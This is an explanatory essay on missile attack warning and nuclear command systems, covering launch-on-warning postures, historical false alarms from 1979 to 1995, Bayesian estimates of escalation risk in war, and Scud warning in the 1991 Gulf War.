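# Missile attack warning, AI and the risk that a conventional war turns nuclear

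## How missile attack warning and strategic command work

Missile attack warning means detecting missile launches and judging whether they amount to an attack. It relies on infrared satellites, large radars, software and crews on permanent watch. Their findings go to a second layer, strategic management, where command posts and planning staffs use their own systems to prepare options for a political leader and, if the leader decides to act, orders for the nuclear forces. The United States and the Soviet Union built both layers during the Cold War so that a surprise attack could not stop them from retaliating. Both layers run day and night, including during conventional wars.

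Military writers call the two layers, together with the radio links and procedures that join them, nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make informed nuclear decisions that can be carried out. The Pentagon gives it five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing their upkeep. It also requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off otherwise, whether by accident or because someone without authority tried to use them. This requirement is known as "always/never". The two aims conflict because most extra checks take time. The American system has more than 250 components, which accumulated over decades without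 a single design. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap that analysts call entanglement.

### From ignition to a decision

The late Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out minute by minute what would happen if Russia fired an intercontinental missile at the United States. His timeline, in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), is unofficial but detailed enough to follow.

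The missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes. About one minute after ignition, an American satellite detects the heat of the exhaust plume. The satellites that do this today belong to the Space-Based Infrared System. Several are in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same region continuously. The data go at once to warning crews at several headquarters.

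Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a redacted 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since, but its logic is basic to missile warning. Crews and computers first distinguish a launch from background noise such as aurora and solar glare (detection). They then use the missile's position and heading to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies (discrimination), and pass the result to the command centres (notification). Under the instruction, the rate of anomalous reports is adjustable. A system set to report fainter signals will miss fewer real launches but raise more false alarms. Strategic Command acknowledged that no setting eliminates false reports.

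By minute four, the crews at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, must give their superiors a first assessment, stating no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. They have had roughly three minutes with the data, all of it from satellites. If their confidence is medium or high, staff reach the president and try to get advisers onto a conference call between minutes four and nine.

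According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers would describe and assess the possible attack for the president, and the head of Strategic Command would explain the options for a response. Blair allots one minute to this briefing, from minute nine to minute ten. He adds that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in real events as well as in exercises, and that those who do join mostly listen unless the president asks them something. Only the president has the authority to order a launch.

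Planners prepare most of the options long in advance. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026; not Hayes) describes a library of standing plans that Strategic Command can adapt to the crisis. They range from a limited response or a strike meant as a signal to counterforce attacks, which target the opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. The president can also hold fire and wait.

From about minute ten to minute fifteen, ground-based radars detect the missiles in mid-flight. Their beams travel in straight lines, so they can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The main American radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Greenland and Britain, and most cover the northern approaches. The crews confirm that an attack is under way, and computers update the predicted impact areas.

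In Blair's account, the president can deliberate until minute 17, which leaves time for the steps that follow. The Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity with a set of codes and sends out a launch order about half the length of a tweet. Missile crews authenticate it, unlock their weapons and fire, and the missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. Mistakes can happen during these steps too. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

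That leaves seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three at best. In practice, the difference is the time spent waiting for radar evidence to add to the satellite warning. A president who begins to weigh a response at minute ten has only satellite data. If the radar picture becomes clear only at minute fifteen, a president who waits for it has two minutes left, even on Blair's schedule.

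All this assumes a long flight. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for regional, hypersonic or submarine-launched missiles. Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*, estimated that Russian leaders would have seven to eight minutes of radar warning against American submarine-launched missiles, a quarter to a third of what American leaders get. In Blair's sequence, the American president has not yet heard the options by then. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, judged that decision time was most worrying in an attack on the national leadership itself. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, giving no warning at all.

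### Why two kinds of sensor

American crews follow a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two sensors based on different physical effects to agree before anyone treats an attack as confirmed. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect their own radio pulses reflected from solid objects. Sunlight on high clouds can look like a rocket plume to a satellite, as it did to Soviet satellites in 1983, but radar would not detect an incoming warhead.

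Some invented numbers show how much the rule can reduce false alarms. Suppose satellites and radars each gave a false attack report on one day in a thousand. If the causes were independent, both would err on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. But the causes are not independent if a fault in a computer that handles data from both sensors puts the same false attack on every screen. American command posts had errors of this kind in 1979 and 1980.

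Accounts differ on when the rule applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays thinks the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president, and in Blair's account the conference is under way before any radar has tracked the missile. Blair's order of events fits the physics better, because the radars cannot detect the missile until it comes into view. In that case, crews need the second detection before they believe the attack is real, but the response process has already started while they wait for it.

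Agreement between two sensors shows that a missile is really there, but not what kind of warhead it carries or what the people who fired it intended. This makes it a good defence in peacetime, when the main worry is detecting a missile that isn't there. During a war many of the missiles are real, and the harder problem is to tell what they are for.

Engineers can unintentionally weaken the rule through sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture. Fusion smooths out noise, saves time and keeps a system working when a single sensor fails. But Richter and Tom (2026) point out in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that a fused result can make it hard to trace a detection back to the sensor it came from. An officer who sees one high-confidence result may not be able to tell whether two sensors agreed or one dominated the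 combined result.

### What software did before machine learning

Computers have been part of attack warning almost from the start. In the late 1950s SAGE, one of the first computer networks, linked American warning systems to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles against Soviet bombers.

Much of the later work is calculation. Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile coasts on a path determined almost entirely by gravity. Its position and velocity at one instant are enough to compute the rest of that path and the area where the warhead will land. A program can do this for each missile in a raid and calculate the time to impact. Saltini and colleagues describe other routine tasks: matching satellite detections with radar tracks, comparing both with intelligence databases, and raising an alert automatically when a signal passes a preset threshold. Other programs show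 leaders their options and the likely consequences, and compose the coded order once a human has decided.

Warning stations send each report over a fast link and over a slower backup that would be more likely to survive an attack. Software at the receiving end deletes the second copy so that one missile is not counted as two. According to Hayes, the errors that Strategic Command expects from its theatre warning crews include "double release" (reporting one missile under two track numbers), false reports, missed launches and misidentified missile types.

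None of this requires machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. Engineers now hope to use it to recognize patterns and combine sensor data faster. They would be adding it to a system in which machines already assemble the picture that leaders depend on, and crews contribute mainly by questioning that picture.

### Which states can launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. It appeals most to states with missiles in fixed silos, because an attacker knows where they are. American officials recognized the possibility by the late 1950s. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the first missile warning radars gave fifteen minutes' notice and provided a rudimentary launch on warning capability. Satellites made that capability more robust in the early 1970s.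 A 1968 Strategic Air Command history called a "fire on warning" doctrine the best military response to submarine-launched missiles aimed at the silos. In a later collection, the National Security Archive (2019) documents how the Carter and Reagan administrations added such options to the main nuclear war plan.

The United States still has the option of firing on warning, and its governments have deliberately been vague about whether they would use it. Hays writes that a president could fire on confirmed warning, fire after the first warheads explode, or ride out the whole attack and then respond. American plans contain elements of each. Lewis uses "launch under attack" to mean firing before the warheads land, while Hays uses it only for firing after the first explosions.

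Russia has a comparable system, with infrared satellites and a chain of Voronezh radars that detect missiles up to 6,000 kilometres away. The military commentator Viktor Litovkin, speaking as an expert and not for the government, told the newspaper Izvestia that the system's main task has always been to warn the leadership of a nuclear attack in time for Russia to launch before the incoming missiles land. Another commentator, Vladislav Shurygin, argued in the same article that the system matters more now that the New START treaty has expired, because Russia and the United States no longer exchange information about their strategic forces.

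China is moving towards the same capability. For decades it stored warheads apart from missiles and planned to retaliate after absorbing a strike, so it had little need for early warning. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) reports that China has probably made progress towards what Chinese texts call "early warning counterstrike". Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre in three to four minutes. Large radars can then corroborate it. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which this posture requires them to be able to do, and they have probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the three new silo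 fields can hold up to 320 launchers.

It is hard to judge how reliable the Chinese system is. Defence24's *Launch on warning*, drawing on a July 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders, reports that China has three to five warning satellites and at least seven large radars. With so few satellites, the loss of one could blind the network. Richter and Tom think China probably has no firm two-sensor rule. They cite Chinese research on fused detection and the praise an official received for removing security measures that slowed command. Much of their case rests on what Chinese authors don't mention, which is weak evidence about a secret system, and they admit they cannot be confident.

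Beijing has not confirmed the posture. A Chinese white paper mentions improvements in "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", but this stops short of what the Pentagon alleges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. In June 2026 the defence ministry repeated China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first (Mahmud, 2026, *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion*). Chinese sources have disagreed about whether launch on warning would break that pledge. According to a 2013 military textbook, it would not, since the enemy would already have fired, but Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said in 2019 that it would.

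On public evidence, France, India and Pakistan do not have a posture of launching before an enemy's warheads arrive. France keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines and aircraft, and a submarine hidden at sea does not need to fire that early. India's declared policy is retaliation, and neither India nor Pakistan is known to have launch-detection satellites of its own. India and Pakistan are still short of time, because missiles can cross between them in minutes. Saltini and colleagues warn that both countries concentrate their command hubs near their political centres, where a few hits could do great damage.

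### How a conventional war can turn nuclear

The standard division in writing on nuclear risk is between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation, based on what the people responsible meant to do. Chernavskikh and Palayer use it in a 2025 paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. For example, a government that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to stop the enemy's offensive. Escalation is inadvertent when a state intends an act but does not foresee how the opponent will interpret it. An air force might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, and the other side might conclude that the attacker is trying to blind it before a nuclear strike. Escalation is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as a launch in response to a false alarm. That launch is accidental even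 though the leader chooses to fire, because the attack being answered never took place.

A single warning system can play a part in all of these, and war changes the conditions it works under. The crews who operate the American infrared satellites at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado usually count between six and twenty missiles on a quiet shift. In wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran, Hayes writes, the two sides may fire hundreds in a day. The same satellites supply both strategic warning, which has to be almost free of error, and theatre warning for troops that shorter-range missiles could reach. Commanders accept more false reports in theatre warning in order to get it faster. In peacetime the operator of a theatre warning station must take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis or a war the site commander may reduce that to one.

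Hayes fears that an error in one region could now spread within seconds through a centralised network, whereas the looser regional commands of the 1980s might have contained it. He infers this from an old, partly redacted document. There are no public figures on how many events the crews detect and dismiss each day.

Any conventional war that involves a nuclear-armed state therefore raises two questions: why its leaders rely more heavily on missile attack warning once the fighting has started, and whether that reliance makes nuclear use more likely. The answer to the second is not obvious. A government that trusts its warning system has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to strike first. But it may have seven minutes or fewer to decide how to interpret one missile, on a day when its crews have already tracked several hundred.

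## Four false alarms, 1979 to 1995, and how war changes the judgment

American, Soviet and Russian officers have had to judge warnings of nuclear attack that turned out to be false. Four of these alarms show what made people doubt what their screens showed. The American ones, in 1979 and 1980, are documented in secret memos and a Senate inquiry. The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 are known mostly from recollections and retellings, so their timing is much less certain.

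American command posts handled a possible attack through three levels of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers worked out what a sensor had detected. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), lists 78 display conferences in 1979 about possible threats to North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Only four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, and no event had ever led to a missile attack conference.

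### Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's command centre in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared in the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow got into the live warning display. According to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD could not reproduce the exact fault. Its staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but there was no money for one.

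Nobody could dismiss the apparent attack as too small or too odd, because its pattern fitted an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

In a secret memo to President Carter, part of the file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how officials recognized the alarm as false. SAC and the Pentagon received some data straight from the satellites and radars as well as NORAD's processed version, and within sixty seconds officials there noticed that the two did not match. The satellites and radars were working and had detected no missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. According to an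 Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in those minutes, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also reports a full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's version deserves more weight because he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the event and with access to the records, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

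The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned enough about the alert to complain privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the complaint had merit. He wrote to his superiors that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The SAC crew phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed land-based missiles approaching, and after another interval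 the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

The false alarm came from a test message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and each command post saw different numbers.

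Ending the alert took much longer than disbelieving the warning. By NORAD's own chronology, the episode lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but such a conference set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming, and it stayed up for several hours.

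Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning recurred, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. This time the command posts resolved the warning without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect such an American alert and respond to it, setting off a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out.

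Engineers gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously had no way to see, and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. According to a Pacific Command history released by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a similar rule that month, barring commanders from raising their force posture on computer-generated threat data unless a sensor directly confirmed the threat.

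Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true if the GAO meant bombers taking off. SAC took early steps towards a takeoff twice in four days, but a launch order would have needed many more decisions by senior people.

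In one well-known story, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, did believe a false alarm. Colonel William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and was about a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, told the story in his memoirs. The National Security Archive placed it in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the call, and the faulty chip produced numbers like 2,200. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski believed in the attack after the crews with direct sensor data had begun to doubt it, because he had only Odom's calls to go on.

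### Petrov's five missiles, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, where computers processed data from the Soviet warning satellites. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, an article about a study by the RAND Corporation, describes what happened. A siren went off and the screen showed a launch from the United States. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov phoned the duty officer and reported a false alarm. More launches then appeared, bringing the total to five, and the message on the screen changed to "Missile attack". Technicians told him that they could not find the missiles on radar or with telescopes. He repeated that it was a false alarm, and the officer passed this up the chain of command. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected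 from the tops of clouds.

*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) gives two reasons why Petrov doubted the warning. It seemed unlikely that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Neither account says how long he remained unsure.

Petrov had less evidence than the Americans had in 1979. They had working satellites that had detected no launches, whereas his false alarm came from the satellites themselves. Radar could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack, because missiles fired from the United States would still have been below the horizon. He had to judge from what he knew about American strategy and Soviet engineering. His superiors later reprimanded him for not following procedure.

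Petrov judged the alarm false even though relations between the superpowers were terrible. A secret American review from 1990, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" that year. According to the RAND study, Soviet leaders had become convinced that an attack was in preparation. So a tense political climate does not always lead people to believe an alarm. But Petrov's main argument depended on the small number of launches, and he would have lost it if the same fault had produced 500.

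### A research rocket, January 1995

In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights, and the Russian warning system registered it as a possible Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the flight in advance, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, call it the only case they know of in which warning data led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

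The radar had not malfunctioned. A real rocket was in the air, and a second sensor would only have confirmed it. The Americans had faced a milder case in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), one missile's predicted impact area at first included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil.

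In both cases, the crews needed a few minutes of tracking. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly concludes from 1983 and 1995 that a warning does not settle what an event means, so leaders need time to reassess it. It also helped that the Cold War was over and Yeltsin had no reason to expect an American attack that morning.

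### Which reasons for doubt would survive a war

In these cases, the best reason to doubt the alarm was that a working sensor had detected no attack. That would still be a good reason during a war, provided the sensor still worked. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's finding that NORAD worried about sabotage and jamming during the Cold War, and that in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

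War would weaken Petrov's argument about numbers more. Five missiles make little sense as the start of a nuclear war out of the blue, but much more sense as a limited strike by a government that is losing a conventional war.

Political expectations could even enter the warning procedure directly. According to Blair, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the general assessment of whether the Soviet Union was likely to attack. If any two of them indicated an attack, that was enough for a high-confidence warning. In calm times this required both satellites and radars to agree, but in a severe crisis, when intelligence would already point to an attack, a false reading from either one could be enough.

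The political scientist Scott Sagan thought the American alarms could have gone worse if they had come at a time of serious tension or coincided with Soviet missile tests. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials might then have been jumpier and launched the bombers or worse. Petrov's handling of the Soviet alarm is evidence against this view, but it is a single case involving one officer.

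### How belief in an alarm depends on what came before it

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the effect of expectations exactly. It starts from a prior probability, meaning how likely an attack was before the alarm, and works out how likely an attack is once the alarm has sounded:

belief = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the prior probability of an attack in a given half hour, d is the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm in a half hour without an attack. The formula divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm, which gives the share of alarms that are real.

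Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose the system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one half hour out of 100,000, or about once every six years. Suppose also that in peacetime the prior probability of an attack in any half hour is 1 in 100 million. Ten billion such half hours would contain 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 100,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 100,000 alarms would be real, so an officer who hears one should put the probability of a real attack at about 0.1%.

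If a conventional war raises the prior to 1 in 100,000 for each half hour, the chance of an enemy attack over a 30-day war is still only about 1.4%. Ten million half hours would now contain 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 100 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real therefore rises to about 50%, even though the satellites, the software and the officer are the same as before.

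War may also change the false-alarm rate. It exposes sensors to more real launches, fires and jamming. Messmer adds that there is little data from nuclear crises for training software, so a model trained on other situations could misread a nuclear crisis. Better software might instead lower the rate. The table shows a tenfold change in each direction.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Prior per half hour | False-alarm chance per half hour | Belief in an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in 30 days |
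|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.1% | about 1 in 70 |
| War | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 50% | about 1 in 70 |
| War, false alarms ten times as common | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 9% | about 1 in 7 |
| War, false alarms ten times as rare | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 91% | about 1 in 700 |

If better software cut the number of alarms during a war to a tenth, alarms would be rare but harder to dismiss. The officer would have good reason to believe each one, even when it was false.

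The risk of a mistaken launch is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders fire on one. If that chance is fixed, making false alarms ten times as rare cuts the risk to a tenth. But leaders may be readier to act on a system they trust. Suppose the chance that a leader fires equals his confidence that the attack is real, so that a leader who is 50% sure fires half the time. Over 30 days of war, the chance of a mistaken launch is then about 1 in 140 with the original system, 1 in 77 with the noisy one and 1 in 765 with the better one. Better software still reduces the risk, but by a factor of about five and a half instead of ten.

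A better warning system can instead raise the risk of a mistaken launch if leaders fire only above a certain level of confidence. Suppose they must be at least 75% sure. They would never fire on an alarm from the original system, which makes them only 50% sure, but would always fire on one from the better system. The improvement would raise the risk of a mistaken launch from zero to about 1 in 700. Real leaders follow no such formula, but a policy of acting only on high-confidence warnings would work in a somewhat similar way.

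The table does not show how reassuring the absence of an alarm can be. If the system detects 99% of attacks, half an hour without an alarm lowers the wartime probability that an attack is under way from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million.

A second sensor matters more than any of these changes. Suppose that, in the wartime alarm with 50% belief, an independent radar that would detect 99% of attacks should have detected the missiles by now but has not. Belief drops from 50% to about 1%. This is roughly what happened in November 1979, and it could happen in a war too. But if the enemy has destroyed the radar, the officer learns nothing from the lack of a detection, and belief stays at 50%.

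### An estimate of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify the risk that the United States or Russia would fire in response to a false alarm. They call the result inadvertent war, though it is usually classed as accidental escalation. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must coincide before a failure occurs. Here, a false alarm has to arise, officers have to pass it up to the leaders, and the leaders have to decide to fire. They assumed that false alarms occur at random at a constant average rate. To get a range of estimates, they had a computer draw values for the uncertain inputs 10,000 times.

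The alarm rates are American figures from 1977 to 1983, when each year had between 43 and 255 relevant display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. The model treats the Russian system as equivalent. It sets the most likely frequency of a severe crisis between the two countries at one every fifty years, which is the rate if only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is counted, and the length of each crisis at between 13 and 30 days.

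The model's rules are looser during a crisis, when an alarm from a single type of sensor can reach the leaders if nobody explains it before the time for a decision runs out. The chance that it remains unexplained is e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average time it takes to explain an alarm. The middle of the model's range for y is about three and a half minutes. At that value, about 1% of such alarms would still be unexplained after 15 minutes, and about 42% after three minutes. This is why a missile from a nearby submarine is so much more dangerous in the model than one from another continent.

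The mean estimate is a 2% chance per year of a launch in response to a false alarm, and the median is 0.9%. The 90% range is wide, from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%.

About half of the mean risk therefore comes from crises, although under the model's inputs the two countries spend only about 14 hours in crisis in an average year. An hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. This result is more directly relevant to conventional war than the headline figure is.

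The weakest input behind these numbers is the chance that leaders would fire once a serious false alarm reached them. For calm periods the paper had a single case, the Norwegian rocket, and its formula turns one case without a launch into an average chance of one in three. For crises it had no cases and let the chance be anything from zero to one, which averages one in two. Someone who thinks leaders would almost always wait will get a far lower risk from the same fault tree. The paper advises readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends. It says its crisis rate is probably too high, but also that it may have missed some ways for the system to fail.

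They also found that cutting the number of false alarms does not cut the risk in proportion. This resembles the effect in the invented example, but the cause is different. The model uses the number of false alarms officers have dismissed in the past to estimate how often they promote one to the highest level. Fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers dismiss them, so the estimated chance of promotion goes up. Because the effect comes from the statistical method, it is not evidence that trust in a better system makes leaders quicker to fire.

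### The objection that no false alarm has led to a launch

No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch. American crews held dozens of conferences a year about possible threats and explained nearly all of the threats at the lowest level. When computers failed, people checked the data against the sensors and got the right answer. Brown told Carter in 1980 that another malfunction would probably happen some day, but that human safeguards left no chance of irretrievable action. Petrov made the right call in one of the worst years of the Cold War, with a new system and no second sensor to check it against.

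This record rules out only the highest estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war, from 1975 to 2012, are enough to reject a yearly risk above about 8% with 95% confidence. The record is consistent with their own mean of 2%, but also with a figure a hundred times smaller. The four alarms alone are even weaker evidence. If each had the same chance of ending in a launch, that chance could be as high as 53% and still be consistent, at the same confidence level, with none of them doing so.

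The main reply to the objection is that none of these alarms occurred during a war between the two powers. Neither side was watching enemy missiles hit its bases, and neither had lost radars to air strikes. A long run of correct judgments in peacetime is good evidence about peacetime and some evidence about war, because crews would still compare their sensors and look for patterns that made no sense. But it cannot show how often leaders would wait if they already expected a nuclear attack and had lost the second sensor.

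The Cuban missile crisis, when American forces were on high alert for about a month, is the closest thing to a test. The National Security Archive notes that there were false warnings then too, some involving NORAD, and that they remained virtually unknown for many years. None led to a launch, which supports the objection. But the United States and the Soviet Union were not at war, and neither was firing missiles at the other's territory.

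## Launch-detection satellites in conventional wars, from Iraq in 1991 to Ukraine in 2026

Since 1991, American crews have also used their infrared satellites to warn of conventional missiles fired in wars. According to Stone's *Orbital Vigilance* (2022), the Pentagon built the satellites to give early warning of Soviet intercontinental missiles, which flew predictable paths.

*Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, traces the use of strategic systems in conventional operations to the 1991 Gulf War. Before then, nuclear warning sensors were used for almost nothing else, and policymakers assumed that no adversary would dare to attack the satellites. After the Gulf War, the United States also used strategic systems for conventional operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, where its opponents had no nuclear weapons and the risk of nuclear escalation was low.

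### Scud warning in 1991

Iraq began firing Scud short-range ballistic missiles soon after an American-led coalition started bombing it on 17 January 1991. Iraq most probably fired 88, 42 at Israel and 46 at the area around Kuwait where coalition forces were operating, according to the US Department of Defense's *Paper examines Iraq’s use of Scuds during Gulf War*.

The satellites of the time belonged to the Defense Support Program, the forerunner of today's Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). When they detected a launch, American crews alerted coalition forces and Israel within minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives the warning time as six minutes, enough to put on a gas mask and reach a shelter.

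The satellites missed few launches, if any. US Space Command counted 97 from the infrared data, according to the US Department of Defense's *V. Iraq’s Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*. That is nine more than the Pentagon's final total, probably in part because some missiles failed soon after launch. But detecting a launch did little to help destroy the launcher, which could hide again within minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports a later claim, based partly on information from a Marine Scud analyst, that air raids destroyed no mobile launchers. The satellites also could not show what a missile was carrying. The troops knew that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so they had to take every alert seriously.

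The US Department of Defense's *VI. False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 false alarms among the coalition forces in about six weeks of war, or roughly three every two days. Crews probably caused most of them by misreading the first infrared detections, since exploding bombs, flares and burning ammunition dumps also give off sudden heat. If each of the 46 Scuds fired at these forces had set off one alert, 57% of all alerts would have been false.

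Some of the false alarms were more convincing because people expected attacks. On the first night of the air war, a Scud warning sent troops around Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, into protective suits. Reports of confirmed impacts and even Scud fragments followed, although Iraq did not fire a missile at the coalition forces until three days later. The 250 members of an army hospital sat in the dark in their masks for two hours. They later heard that a radar had mistaken returning American B-52 bombers for Scuds.

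The Patriot batteries, which fired interceptors at incoming missiles, produced false alarms of their own. Stray signals from American radar planes, jamming equipment and airport radars entered through the open back of the Patriot radar, and flawed software treated them as missiles. Computers controlled the firing without input from the soldiers. The Pentagon found that the batteries had fired 22 or 24 interceptors at 20 false targets.

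The first of these incidents, on 18 January, came without warning from the satellites or other national sensors. In November 1979, officers had rejected a false attack within minutes because of a similar mismatch. No soldier in the Patriot batteries had the job of checking for such a mismatch before the computer fired. The army later changed the software, covered the backs of the radars with improvised shrouds and let the operators decide when to fire. The Pentagon found no evidence that Patriots engaged false targets after 23 January.

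### From a wartime improvisation to a standing service

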